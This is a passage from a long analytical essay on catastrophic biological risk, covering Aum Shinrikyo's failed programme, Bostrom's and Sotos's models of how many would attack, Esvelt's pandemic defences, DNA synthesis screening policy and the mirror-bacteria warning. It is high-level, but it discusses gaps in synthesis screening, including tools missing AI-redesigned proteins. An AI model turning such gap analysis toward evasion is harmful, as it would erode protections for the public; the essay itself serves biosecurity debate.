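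The feel that Danzig described is tacit knowledge, the kind of practical skill that bomb designers learn from senior colleagues. Such knowledge is central to the work of Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University. In *Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) challenged the common belief that knowledge about biological weapons passes easily between groups, and she developed the argument in a 2014 book with the same main title.

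She starts from the fact that living organisms are unpredictable, so people who work with them constantly have to solve new problems. Much of the skill they need is never written down, because it is hard to put into words or because nobody realized it mattered. Some of it is spread across a team, so that each member knows only a part. A programme's success therefore depends on whether its people stay together, talk freely and learn from one another. Philip Egert gives an example from influenza research in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016), a set of reviews of the book. One famous study took ten years to prepare and four more to carry out, but the published article was only eight pages long.

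Money does not easily make up for missing skill. By the book's figures, the Soviet Union spent about $35 billion on biological weapons over sixty years, yet its work on engineered microbes never got past an exploratory stage. Aum spent about $10 million over six years. The need for tacit knowledge did not stop the Soviet programme from producing anthrax bacteria by the hundreds of tons, as Lynn Eden points out in her introduction to the reviews. But a small group has to build up the necessary skills before the police stop it, without the decades a state can spend.

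Secrecy makes this harder, because people who are hiding can't consult outsiders or move freely. Aum avoided the ordinary suppliers of microbes for fear that someone would trace the purchase. In 1990, police who didn't know about the weapons programme set it back by arresting three of the cult's leaders over a fraudulent land deal. The cult assumed a raid was coming and dismantled its weapons facilities. It also lost practical knowledge when it moved its work from Tokyo to Mount Fuji for security.

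Asahara was another obstacle. Nehorayoff, Ash and Smith (2016), who studied the cult's nuclear and chemical projects, blame unchecked fantasy, ideological constraints, and capricious leadership. Asahara's own explanation for the biological failures was that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

How reassuring this is depends on how typical Aum was. Bleek warns that much of the failure came from bungling that another group might avoid, and that the cult kept trying after each failure. Aum is also only one, very strange case. Still, an apocalyptic group probably needs an unusual leader and a lot of unquestioning obedience, both of which are bad for laboratory work.

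Eden asks whether the argument will hold for precise gene editing, which arrived as Ouagrham-Gormley was finishing her book. According to George Mason University (2024), Ouagrham-Gormley thinks that even AI does not remove the barrier, because new tools create problems that take new expertise to solve. This has often been true, but the next tool could be an exception.

### How many people would do it?

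Aum shows that the apocalyptic residual is not empty. Bostrom gives a statistical argument that it will always contain somebody. Any randomly chosen person has some small chance of wanting to cause mass destruction, whether out of hatred, revenge, greed, delusion or curiosity, so a large enough population will include some people who want to. He adds that the idea would occur to many more people once somebody had done it.

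He considers it plausible that no punishment would deter some people, and that they make up more than one in a million. He offers no data, so the figure is best treated as a guess. If *N* people are capable and each has a chance *p* of being willing, the probability that at least one of them is willing is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, and the expected number who are willing is *N* × *p*.

| Capable people | *p* = 1 in 10 million | *p* = 1 in 1 million | *p* = 1 in 100,000 |
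|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 0.3% | 3% | 26% |
| 1 million | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1 billion | near certain (about 100 people) | near certain (about 1,000 people) | near certain (about 10,000 people) |

If a technology is so easy that a billion people can use it, somebody will be willing at any of these values of *p*, so Bostrom's conclusion does not depend much on his guess at *p*. It depends heavily on that guess if the technology still takes expertise and only 30,000 specialists can use it.

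### Skill and malice

The formula assumes that capable people are as likely to be willing as anyone else, but they are probably less likely. Becoming a skilled biologist takes years of patient work with other people, and it usually leads to a career the person would not want to lose. Someone consumed by hatred or delusion may not get through the training, and colleagues might notice the signs in someone who did. If specialists are ten times less likely to be willing than the average person, the 3% in the table falls to 0.3%.

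On the other hand, people with the motive may try to learn the skill or find someone who has it. Asahara could not have made sarin himself, but he had followers who could. The motive and the skill can belong to different people, so studying the psychology of individual scientists can't settle the question.

Bleek knows of only two cases in which anyone outside a government tried to make and spread anthrax or an airborne biological weapon. One was Aum, which wanted mass death but had too little skill. The other was the set of anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at an army laboratory, had sent them, though he died before any trial and some scientists doubt the conclusion. The sender clearly had access to dangerous material but told readers in some of the letters to take penicillin, which suggests the aim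 was not to kill as many people as possible. Neither case combined great skill with a wish for mass death, though two cases prove very little.

This protection weakens as a technology becomes easier to use, because its users are no longer limited to experts, who are unusually unlikely to do harm. If anyone can use it, so can every dangerous person in the population. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, fears that AI will have this effect by giving skill to people who have only the motive.

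### What halving the residual would achieve

Bostrom thinks that reducing the number of such people, for example through better mental health care or less extremism, would help surprisingly little. He estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would plausibly cut the risk from Type-1 vulnerabilities by only 5% or 10%.

The estimate follows from great uncertainty about how destructive a future technology would be. Suppose that *R* people are able and willing to attack, and that *M* attackers are needed to devastate civilization. Devastation follows if *M* is no greater than *R*. Bostrom treats *M* as log-uniform, so it is as likely to lie between 1 and 10 as between 10 and 100, or between 100 and 1,000. Halving *R* prevents devastation only if *M* lies between *R*/2 and *R*, an interval that covers log₁₀ 2, or about 0.30, of an order of magnitude. If the possible values of *M* span *k*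 orders of magnitude, halving *R* therefore lowers the probability of devastation by about 0.30/*k*, which is 10 percentage points if *k* is 3 and 5 if *k* is 6.

These are percentage points, and they equal Bostrom's percentages only if devastation was almost certain to begin with. If *R* lies in the middle of a range of six orders of magnitude, the probability of devastation falls from 50% to 45%, which reduces the risk by a tenth.

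The result also depends on the residual being fairly large. If 30,000 people are capable of an attack, one in a million is willing and a single attack is enough for catastrophe, halving the willing share cuts the risk from about 3% to about 1.5%. Reducing the number of dangerous people therefore works best while few people have access to the technology. Bostrom recognizes this, and suggests that a new technology might at first be usable only by people in a particular type of laboratory, where closer screening of job applicants could make a real difference for a few years.

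### How long civilization would last

In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, the physician John Sotos estimates how soon an attack would come. His model gives each of *E* actors a yearly chance *P* of ending civilization. When *P* is small, catastrophes arrive at a rate of about *E* × *P* a year, so the mean wait is about 1/(*E* × *P*) years. The median wait is shorter, at about 0.7/(*E* × *P*) years, because a few civilizations last much longer by chance and raise the mean.

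To get an idea of *E*, Sotos searched PubMed, a database of biomedical research, for papers on genetic techniques published from 2008 to 2015. He found more than 1.5 million authors' names, nearly 180,000 of them on five or more papers. These people might be able to end civilization if somebody discovered a sufficiently dangerous technique, though he does not claim that they could do so today.

If such a discovery gave 10,000 people the ability, and each had a one-in-ten-million chance of using it in a given year, the mean wait for a catastrophe would be 1,000 years and the median about 700, but there would be a 1% chance of one within the first ten years. Sotos also imagines a future in which a million hospital workers routinely engineer viruses to treat patients. To keep the ten-year risk to 1%, *P* would then have to be below one in a billion, which he suspects human nature may not allow.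 If *E*, the number of capable actors, grows by 1% a year, a median wait of 600 years falls to about 190.

Sotos's *P* can't be compared directly with Bostrom's one in a million, because *P* is a yearly chance and Bostrom's figure is a share of people. If one person in a million would act at some point in an adult life of 50 years, *P* is about one in 50 million. With 180,000 capable people, the median wait would be about 190 years. This is within Sotos's range for humanity, which is decades to centuries even on optimistic assumptions about psychology.

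The weakest part of the estimate is *E*, which should include only people who can do everything from obtaining the weapon to delivering it. The man who ran Aum's biological programme had done doctoral research in virology, but his weapons harmed nobody. A count of published authors is therefore likely to be far too high, and if it is a hundred times too high, the true wait is a hundred times longer.

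Sotos based his model on an earlier calculation by a researcher named Cooper. Cooper gave each of ten billion people a one-in-ten-million yearly chance of releasing a disease that kills half of humanity, and found that extinction would take 8,000 years on average. But those numbers imply about a thousand attacks in the first year. The first would probably come within hours and would far exceed Bostrom's threshold, so civilization could end almost immediately even if extinction took thousands of years. Humanity presumably lasts so long in the calculation because each attack also kills half of the potential attackers.

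### Killing many, risking everyone, wanting extinction

Estimates of *p* also depend on what a person has to be willing to do. Some people may want to kill a great many others but expect the rest of the world to carry on. Others, like the extortionists and curious people on Bostrom's list, may be willing to risk a global catastrophe without wanting one. Still others may want humanity to end. These three types could differ greatly in number and would choose different weapons. A group with a political cause, for example, has good reason to avoid a contagious disease that would also kill its supporters.

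The philosopher Émile Torres has studied people who would want to kill everyone, whom Torres calls omnicidal agents, and complains that researchers have paid much more attention to dangerous tools than to the people who might use them. Those people could include religious believers who want to bring on the apocalypse, radical environmentalists, and lone individuals who hate humanity. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Determining the True Extent of Terrorism's Existential Threat* says some people might also conclude that ending all human life is the only way to end suffering, but it calls such motives "by no means common among terrorists". It cites RISE, a small environmental group in 1970s Chicago that wanted to destroy humanity and repopulate the Earth with a few like-minded revolutionaries.

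RISE and Aum both planned for their own members to survive, so neither strictly wanted human extinction, although both wanted far more deaths than Bostrom's threshold requires. Counting only people who want everyone dead would leave out these two groups, which are among the clearest examples of the apocalyptic residual. It would also leave out people who merely accept the risk, who may well be the largest group.

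Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023) ask in *Existential Terrorism* whether terrorists could destroy humanity. They find that several violent groups have shown an interest in doing so, but that "their ambition has historically vastly outweighed their capability". They consider direct attacks, sabotage of a defence against some other threat to humanity, and indirect harm from destabilizing the wider system, for instance by provoking a conflict between states. An indirect route needs much less technical skill, but the outcome would depend on how governments reacted. Kallenborn says in George Mason University's *Schar School Scholar Warns of Existential Threats to Humanity by Terrorists* (2023) that most terrorists are probably not interested in ending humanity.

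We can't get a value for *p* from records of groups that have sought such weapons. Those records cover only people who tried when success was very unlikely and who were noticed, while Bostrom's argument depends on how many people would try if it were easy.

### Why there is so little terrorism

Sceptics can point out that people rarely attempt mass murder by any method. David Manheim, who founded a research organization concerned with long-term risks, told Transformer that anyone thinking about terrorism should begin by asking why it is so rare. He said that most people don't want to do it and are busy with other things, and that the people who want to do it rarely have the expertise or resources.

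After Aum's attacks, several senior public figures and political scientists predicted that terrorists would cause mass casualties with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon within five or ten years. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) looks back on these predictions about 25 years later, when nothing on the scale people feared had happened.

Another reassuring fact, reported in Transformer, is that biological attacks are extremely rare even though the United States alone produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biology and medicine every year. At that rate, about 250,000 people earn these degrees in 25 years. If one in 10,000 were willing to cause mass death, there would be about 25 such people, and the lack of attacks would be surprising. But if the share were one in a million, as Bostrom guesses, the chance of even one would be only 22%. The rarity of attacks is therefore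 good evidence against a large residual among biologists, but almost no evidence against one of the size Bostrom has in mind.

Few people have been both willing and able to carry out such attacks, either because few wanted to or because few had the skill. If the main reason is that few people are willing, making weapons easier to build would change little. If it is that few have the skill, the past is a poor guide to how often attacks would happen once that skill became easy to acquire.

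One way to separate the two is to look at violence that takes no special skill. Well over a billion people can drive, and almost any of them could drive into a crowd. If ten of them a year did so to kill as many people as possible, the yearly rate would be about one in 100 million, or one in two million over 50 years of driving, which is not far from Bostrom's guess. Vehicle attacks also support his point about imitation. After a man killed 86 people with a lorry in Nice in 2016, attackers used vehicles in Berlin, London and Barcelona within about a year.

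But a driver who attacks a crowd can kill a few dozen people, or a hundred at most, and knows it. Nobody can tell how many of these attackers would have chosen a weapon that killed a hundred million. Some would surely have refused to use it, while other people, who see no point in killing a few dozen strangers, might have been drawn to it.

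## Engineered pandemics and the time defences need

Unlike Aum's sarin, which could hurt only people who came near it, a contagious disease can reach people the attacker never went near, because each person who catches it can pass it on. This is the main reason an engineered pandemic is the usual example of a possible black ball. An engineered pandemic is also a good test of the fourth condition, that no defence stops the attack in time, because the outbreak keeps growing while defenders respond.

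### Why a disease is unlike a bomb

Epidemiologists measure how contagious a disease is by its reproduction number, *R*, the average number of people each infected person infects. If *R* is 3, one case leads to about 59,000 new ones in the tenth round of infection and more than 14 million in the fifteenth. At five days a round, fifteen rounds take about eleven weeks. Real epidemics slow down as people become immune or stay at home, but they spread without further work from the attacker. A single release might therefore be enough to reach Bostrom's threshold, which would take about 1,230 attacks with a weapon that kills a million people at a time.

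An engineered disease that infected half of humanity would have to kill 30% of the people who caught it to kill 15% of the world's population. Covid-19 was far less deadly. The World Health Organization estimates that the pandemic caused about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, or 0.2% of the population, and world output fell by only about 3% in 2020 before recovering. But smallpox killed roughly 30% of the people who caught its common form and still spread widely for centuries, so a disease can be both that deadly and widespread.

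Defenders do not have to prevent every infection, because an epidemic shrinks once *R* falls below 1. If *R* starts at 3, blocking just over two thirds of transmissions is enough. For measles, with an *R* of around 15, the figure is about 93%. The effects of independent measures multiply, so two that each halve transmission bring *R* down from 3 to 0.75, and the epidemic dies out. Bombs have no such threshold, since stopping two thirds of them still leaves a third of the damage.

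### Thousands of people

Joy worried in 2000 that genetic engineering would need only knowledge, and in some ways the field has moved in that direction. Biologists study dangerous viruses with much the same equipment they use to develop vaccines, so governments can't guard that equipment as they guard a plutonium plant. Companies also make DNA to sequences that researchers supply. In 2017, as Transformer recounts, scientists used such DNA to recreate horsepox, a virus harmless to people but related to smallpox.

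Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has made the best-known case that this is heading towards disaster. In *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022), he warned that within a decade tens of thousands of people might each be able to start a pandemic alone. The price of gene-length DNA had fallen a thousandfold in twenty years. A typical new technique took about five years to get from a leading laboratory to undergraduates, and 12 or 13 to get to secondary-school students.

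He estimated that about 30,000 people with doctorates already had the skills to assemble some viruses from published instructions. The United States had awarded about 2,500 doctorates in virology in twenty years, and he assumed that at least three times as many scientists in neighbouring fields could do the same work, bringing the American total to 10,000. He also assumed that the country trains about a third of all such scientists worldwide.

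These people lacked only the knowledge of what to make. When Esvelt wrote, nobody had publicly identified a virus likely to cause a new pandemic, and vaccines, treatments or existing immunity gave some protection against the notorious old ones. He feared that well-meaning researchers would supply this knowledge. To prevent outbreaks, some were looking for animal viruses that might infect people, and they planned to publish a ranked list. He thought this would be like publishing the design of a bomb when thousands of people already had the parts.

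The figure of 30,000 is open to the same objection as Sotos's count of published authors, because following a protocol is only one part of an attack. Esvelt believes that detailed instructions have largely replaced tacit knowledge, but Ouagrham-Gormley would dispute this.

He also guesses that once somebody publishes such a virus, the chance of a deliberate release would be at least 1% a year, which he calls "quite conservative". Spread over 30,000 people, that gives each person a one-in-three-million chance of releasing it each year, or about one in 75,000 over a 40-year career. The career figure is more than ten times Bostrom's one in a million, which would put the yearly risk below 0.1%. Esvelt might reply that people with the motive would get the training, since he thinks a modern Unabomber would probably study virology.

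His practical conclusion holds even if the risk is much lower than he guesses, though. He calculates that at 1% a year, publicly identifying these viruses would kill a hundred people for every one it might save. At a tenth of that risk, the ratio is still ten to one. The calculation depends more on his other assumption that there are over a hundred times as many pandemic-capable viruses in nature as there are severe pandemics in a century. If so, any particular virus that researchers find would probably never have caused a pandemic naturally.

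### Weeks to spread, months to vaccinate

Covid-19 vaccines arrived faster than those for any earlier new disease, and a vaccine of the same type now takes about a day to design. Testing, manufacturing and delivering it take far longer. The G7 countries, including the United States, therefore aim to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of sequencing a new virus.

| Event | Time |
|---|---|
| Scientists design a vaccine | About a day after sequencing |
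| A vaccine is ready, under the present target | 100 days after sequencing |
| Omicron had infected about a quarter of Americans | 100 days after sequencing |
| Britain began giving the public Covid-19 vaccines | About 11 months after sequencing |
| Essential workers receive protective equipment | Days after the warning, if governments have stockpiled it |
| Air-cleaning equipment reduces infections | At once, if it is already running |

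Omicron, the Covid-19 variant that appeared in late 2021, is Esvelt's main evidence that vaccines alone are too slow. By day 100 it had infected a quarter of the United States and perhaps half of Europe. Even if governments had met their target, the vaccine would have arrived just as much of the population was recovering, and factories would still have had to make most of the doses.

But Omicron is close to a worst case for speed. It was extremely contagious, and by then most governments had stopped trying hard to contain the virus. The original strain spread much more slowly once people changed their behaviour. A national survey in Spain, one of the worst-hit countries, found antibodies in only about 5% of people in the spring of 2020, a little over 100 days after scientists published the virus's sequence. People would presumably be even more careful with a disease that killed a third of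 its victims. But they can't all stay at home, because somebody has to run the power stations and deliver the food. Esvelt's worst fear is that these workers would stop coming in, and that the resulting collapse would kill people the virus had never reached.

Speed matters most here, as Esvelt knows from his own work. In 2013 he thought of the gene drive, a way to use gene editing to push an altered gene through a whole wild species. It could help to eradicate malaria, but it could also damage ecosystems. He told nobody until he was confident that defenders would have the advantage, because a gene drive takes many generations to spread, sequencing reveals it easily, and a second gene drive can overwrite it. The first laboratory experiment confirmed that the overwriting worked, and he says he and his colleagues reported the result only for that reason. Defenders would also have a chance against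 a disease that spread more slowly than HIV, because they could distribute a vaccine faster than the disease spread. Somebody would have to develop that vaccine first, though, and there is still none for HIV after 40 years.

### Delay, detect, defend

Esvelt proposes three lines of defence. One is delay, which means keeping knowledge and materials from people who would misuse them. He wants a treaty, modelled on the nuclear test ban, to prohibit the few experiments that show whether a virus could cause a pandemic. A terrorist could fake such results, so nobody would believe a threat until reputable scientists had confirmed it. The treaty would therefore only have to stop reputable scientists. He would also make institutions buy insurance against catastrophes their research might cause, so that insurers have to put a price on the risk.

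The American government has since moved part of the way. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026) describes a July 2026 policy that bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". Such research could make a biological agent more harmful, for instance by making it spread more easily, and could have serious consequences for society. Researchers can still apply to do some work in this area after extra review. The policy is only an American funding rule, whereas a treaty would have to bind everyone.

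Detection would rely on sequencing all the genetic material in sewage from airports and aircraft, and looking for anything that is increasing exponentially. This could reveal a pathogen that nobody had identified in advance, even one that causes no symptoms for years. Esvelt estimated that covering every port of entry in the United States would cost less than $1 billion a year, and a basic global network tens of millions. Early warning is valuable because infections grow exponentially. If they double every four days, detecting the disease 12 days earlier means that an eighth as many people have it when the response begins.

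His third line, defence, relies mostly on non-medical measures. He wants governments to stockpile comfortable battery-powered respirators for the workers who provide food, water, power, policing and health care, who make up roughly 10% of the American population. These respirators would have to filter extremely well, because by his rough estimate, someone sharing a small room with a measles patient might be exposed to 10,000 infectious doses, and a good respirator in perfect condition would still let through between one and six.

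The other measure is to clean the air in buildings all the time, with better ventilation and a kind of ultraviolet light that kills viruses but does not seem to penetrate the outer layer of the skin or eyes. Each small dose removes about 90% of the pathogens in the air, so two doses remove 99%. Unlike a stockpile of respirators, cleaner air could pay for itself in years without a pandemic. Common infectious diseases cost the American economy about $300 billion in 2017, or $2,000 per worker, so employers would have a reason to install the lights before any attack.

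Esvelt says these measures together could make civilization "virtually immune" to the misuse of biology, which goes well beyond the evidence he had. In 2022 nobody had yet developed a respirator that met his standard, or tested how much the light reduces infections among people. The lamps cost $10,000 to $20,000 a year for every 100 square metres, and the cheaper LEDs he hoped for would have to become about 50 times more efficient. But the obstacles he lists mostly involve cost, testing and engineering, and are less daunting than trying to vaccinate the world in a few weeks.

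### Checking orders for DNA

Screening orders for synthetic DNA is the most developed part of the delay strategy. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack explains how companies like his do this. Software compares each order with databases of sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, staff look into the customer, the institution and the purpose before deciding whether to make the DNA. Screening takes time and money and sometimes loses a sale, so a company that skips it can undercut one that doesn't.

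Screening of gene synthesis orders has been voluntary for most of its history. Members of an industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, had an estimated 80% of the world market in 2022. Their screening offers much less than 80% protection, because an attacker can choose a company that doesn't screen. Some advocates therefore want to keep it unclear which companies those are. An attacker who has to guess will usually pick a company that screens, and a suspicious order may lead to a police visit.

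The US government issued voluntary guidance on nucleic acid screening in 2010, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). A framework released in 2024 then made screening a condition of federal research money. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. More than 400 days later, Senator Ossoff was still asking whether they had, in a letter released by his office (Office of Senator Ossoff, 2026).

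The replacement came on 5 November 2026. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the requirements. Anyone who receives federal life-sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. These suppliers must check their customers and screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the "letters" of DNA. Benchtop machines that print DNA inside a laboratory must not run any job that an approved screening system has not authorized, apart from limited offline use under set conditions. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding and be ineligible for more for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

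It does not bind privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, and a supplier that serves only them has little reason to screen. A cult with its own money, as Aum had, would fall outside it. Two bills in Congress would extend screening to the whole American market. The Senate bill would have the Secretary of Commerce require all gene synthesis providers to check orders and customers, according to the National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) announced an open letter calling for such a law. The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and leaders of companies that make DNA.

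Europe has fewer biosecurity rules in force. The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act with new biosecurity safeguards in December 2025, but full negotiations had not begun by June 2026, according to Mondaq's *Bridging The Gap* (2026). In its 2024 guidance, the British government asks companies to screen but does not require them to. *Competitive Compliance* (Hovde, Weathers and Franz, 2026) cites an analysis for the UK which found that screening brings about £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent. Any such figure depends heavily on a guess about how likely an attack is, but screening is cheap enough to be worthwhile even if that likelihood is not very high.

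Even a universal screening rule would only work as well as the screening software. In 2025 Wittmann and colleagues reported in *Science* that screening tools had missed some AI-redesigned versions of dangerous proteins, and that a patch then caught most but not all of them. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) say that screening only long pieces of DNA is no longer adequate because of new laboratory techniques, and that AI agents may expose weaknesses in many current procedures. They admit that screening might one day become less useful than they had hoped, even though their employer, Sentinel Bio, funds efforts to improve it. One of their goals is for 90% of suppliers to correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests by 2030. They also say that, as far as they can tell, nobody works full-time on securing benchtop machines.

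Screening is therefore a way to gain time. Esvelt thinks a secure, universal version could cut unauthorized access more than a hundredfold, though he has an interest in the idea because he co-founded a foundation that offers free screening. He accepts that it would not stop well-resourced groups that can make their own DNA.

### Limits on the worst case

A virus that quickly kills or immobilizes its host has less opportunity to spread, so natural selection tends to trade deadliness against transmission. This is an obstacle for anyone designing a pathogen as a weapon, but it does not rule out a catastrophe. The trade-off is weak when people are infectious for a long time before they fall ill, as with HIV, which kills nearly everyone it infects if untreated. Natural selection also takes many generations, so a pandemic could do its damage before the virus evolved to be milder.

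A stronger reason for doubt is that nobody can reliably predict how well a new virus would spread among people. Esvelt agrees, and his treaty depends on it. Computer models could not predict this when he wrote, and experiments on cells and animals only raise or lower scientists' confidence. An attacker who had altered a virus would not know if it worked, and most changes to a working virus presumably make it less effective.

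In *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, Jason Kaelber (2026), who studies how viruses jump between species, argues that AI tools help moderately skilled people to change existing viruses but can't invent entirely new ones, and that nobody can make a virus without materials from the biology supply chain. He concludes that countries should concentrate on preparing to fight pandemics of viruses they already know. If he is right, countries need largely the same defences against terrorists as against natural pandemics, which makes those defences much easier to justify to people who think an attack is unlikely.

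### The bet between Rees and Pinker

The sceptics' best-known argument is that biological attacks are rare, and two famous scientists made a bet on the risk. Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, predicted on the website Long Bets that one case of bioterror or "bioerror" would cause a million casualties within six months, and that it would begin by the end of 2020. By "bioerror" he meant an accident with the same effect as an attack. In 2017 the psychologist Steven Pinker bet $400 against him, with the winnings to go to charity. Under the terms quoted by Ostertag in *All We Have Is Each Other*, casualties would ideally include people who needed hospital treatment, so the bet did not require a million deaths.

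The two men explained their reasoning in a joint article, *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (Rees, 2021). Pinker thought that few people want senseless destruction, that fewer still have the knowledge and discipline to engineer a superbug, and that complex plots tend to fail through mishaps, incompetence, defection or surveillance. He also argued that an extreme event that has never happened is unlikely to happen in any given period. Rees replied that averages mislead when one rare disaster can outweigh many good years, and that even one successful plot is too many if the damage spreads worldwide.

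Covid-19 then caused well over a million casualties. The bet excluded natural pandemics, so the result depended on where the virus had come from. In January 2021 most experts thought it had jumped from animals to people, which would have made Pinker the winner. But neither man thought they could dismiss a leak from a laboratory in Wuhan, and they agreed at once to postpone the decision. In June 2021 they wrote that the bet might never be settled. Ridley, a science writer and a friend of both men, later reported that one of them would pay at the end of the year. He expected Rees to pay, and thought this would be the wrong result.

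Whoever deserves the $400, the bet provides little evidence about the apocalyptic residual. If the virus leaked from a laboratory, Rees was right about error, which requires no intent to kill and is closer to Bostrom's Type-0 vulnerability than to Type-1. If it came from animals, Pinker won, but the bet covered only about four years. Even if Esvelt's 1% annual risk had applied throughout, there was a 96% chance that no deliberate pandemic would begin in that time.

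## Mirror bacteria: a danger recognised before anyone could build it

Bostrom thinks it is hopeless to ask people to stop inventing things in general, but sensible to hold back particular lines of research. This only works if someone recognises the danger early and the people who could build the technology agree not to. Mirror bacteria are the best test of this so far. Nobody has made one, and probably nobody will be able to for at least ten years, but many of the scientists who hoped to make one have already given up the idea.

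### What a mirror bacterium would be

Many molecules come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand, a property chemists call chirality. Both forms contain the same atoms joined in the same order, but you can't turn one so that it matches the other exactly. All known life makes its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA and RNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would be like an ordinary bacterium with all these molecules reversed.

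With suitable food and no other organisms around, a mirror bacterium would live just as its natural counterpart does. It would behave differently when it met natural life, because the molecules of living things mostly recognize each other by shape. In Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, compares the mismatch to a left glove that won't fit a right hand.

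Evolution can't produce a mirror bacterium from existing life, because it works in small steps and would have to reverse the handedness of a cell's molecules all at once. The danger therefore exists only if people create it. Pandemic viruses, by contrast, will keep arising naturally whatever scientists agree to do.

### Why natural defences might fail

Immune cells detect bacteria using receptors that fit common bacterial molecules, and these receptors would probably fit the mirror versions badly. Later stages of the immune response might fail too. The body normally cuts up an invader's proteins and displays the pieces, which helps to start antibody production. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) cites experiments in which mirror proteins resisted this cutting and did not reliably trigger antibodies.

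Bacteria regularly get into the body through tiny breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and the immune system usually clears them, but a mirror bacterium might keep growing. Cooper and Sweere (2026), in *Microbial Primer*, argue that it would be extremely dangerous even without toxins or the other traits that usually make bacteria harmful. Animals and plants also detect microbes by their handedness, so the same bacterium might infect a great many species.

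Outside the body, viruses called phages kill many bacteria, but they could not infect a mirror bacterium. Microbes that eat other bacteria might not be able to digest it. It would have trouble feeding because many nutrients have the wrong handedness for it, but some nutrients have no handedness. Adamala and colleagues think there are enough of these for mirror versions of common bacteria to grow in many natural environments and inside animals.

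A bacterium that could live in soil or water would not depend on keeping its hosts alive, so it would not be limited by the trade-off between deadliness and spread that restrains viruses. The respirators and clean indoor air that Esvelt recommends against pandemics would not help much, because they can't protect crops. Some existing antibiotics would work on infected people, according to the Government Office for Science's *Mirror life* (2025), the notes from an expert meeting called by the British government. But nobody could treat whole ecosystems. Widespread crop failures could push the disaster past Bostrom's threshold even if doctors saved most of their patients.

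### How the warning came about

After a team made the first mirror protein in 1992, chemists at Purdue University briefly pointed out that escaped mirror organisms would be immune to attack by normal life. Synthetic biologists didn't take this seriously because such organisms seemed so remote, according to Ornes (2026) in *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*. Some even thought mirror life would be unusually safe. The geneticist George Church and his co-author Ed Regis suggested in their book *Regenesis* that it could be a closed system, unable to affect other life (*From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life*).

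In February 2019 about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met to suggest exciting projects for the US National Science Foundation, and mirror bacteria became a leading candidate. John Glass, who builds synthetic cells at the J. Craig Venter Institute, told Ornes that everybody there thought the idea was cool. He also recalled that no immunologist or infectious disease specialist was in the room. The foundation then awarded a $3 million grant to "design, construct, and safely deploy synthetic mirror cells", according to Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*. The recipients included Adamala and the biochemist Michael Kay.

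In the same year Open Philanthropy, a foundation interested in catastrophic risks, began funding Esvelt's work on biosecurity, including mirror life. He grew worried, and in February 2022 he described his reasoning to David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, hoping Relman would find a mistake. Relman couldn't, so he asked leading ecologists and immunologists, and they couldn't either. By early 2024 a larger group, including Adamala, was trying to disprove the claim that mirror cells would threaten humanity.

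In Bostrom's terms, mirror bacteria were a ball whose texture gave a clue to its colour, meaning that the danger could be recognised before anyone could build them. Recognising it took people from several fields, because chemists did not know how far biologists had got with synthetic cells, and neither group knew much about immunity. It also took a foundation willing to pay somebody to look for risks. Other fields may contain warnings like the one from 1992 that nobody has followed up.

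### What the scientists claimed and asked for

Thirty-eight scientists published their warning in *Science* in December 2024, along with a 299-page technical report. The group included two Nobel laureates and 16 members of national academies, according to Think Global Health. Adamala, Kay, Glass and Church all signed. Glass told Ornes that he started to feel ill when he realized where his twenty years of work might lead.

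They said they could not rule out that a mirror bacterium would spread through many ecosystems and cause lethal infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including humans. Most of them had been sceptical at first. They called their analysis "necessarily uncertain" and gave no probability of disaster. IFLScience's *What are mirror bacteria and are they a threat to humanity* reports that Kay said there was not enough information to estimate the risk definitively.

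They thought the capability was at least a decade away, and Think Global Health gives a range of 10 to 30 years. Members of the British meeting thought it would take longer, "at least decades", though they could not rule out a sudden breakthrough. James Smith runs the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a charity that grew out of the warning. He told 80,000 Hours that people estimate the cost at $500 million to $1 billion.

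The signatories recommended that nobody create mirror organisms, even ones with built-in safeguards, unless compelling evidence of safety emerges. They asked governments not to permit research with that aim, and funders to say publicly that they would not pay for it. They also wanted nobody to make certain advanced components, such as a complete mirror genome. But they asked for no new limits on research into individual mirror molecules, which can't reproduce. These can make good drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, and some are already on sale.

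At first, the danger would be closest to Bostrom's Type-0, since only a well-funded laboratory could make a mirror bacterium and the most likely disaster would be an accident. It could later become Type-1. Adamala and colleagues warn that others could copy the method, and that removing the safeguards from an existing mirror bacterium would be fairly easy. Small groups would then have most of what a large laboratory had spent hundreds of millions of dollars to develop.

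### Doubts about the danger

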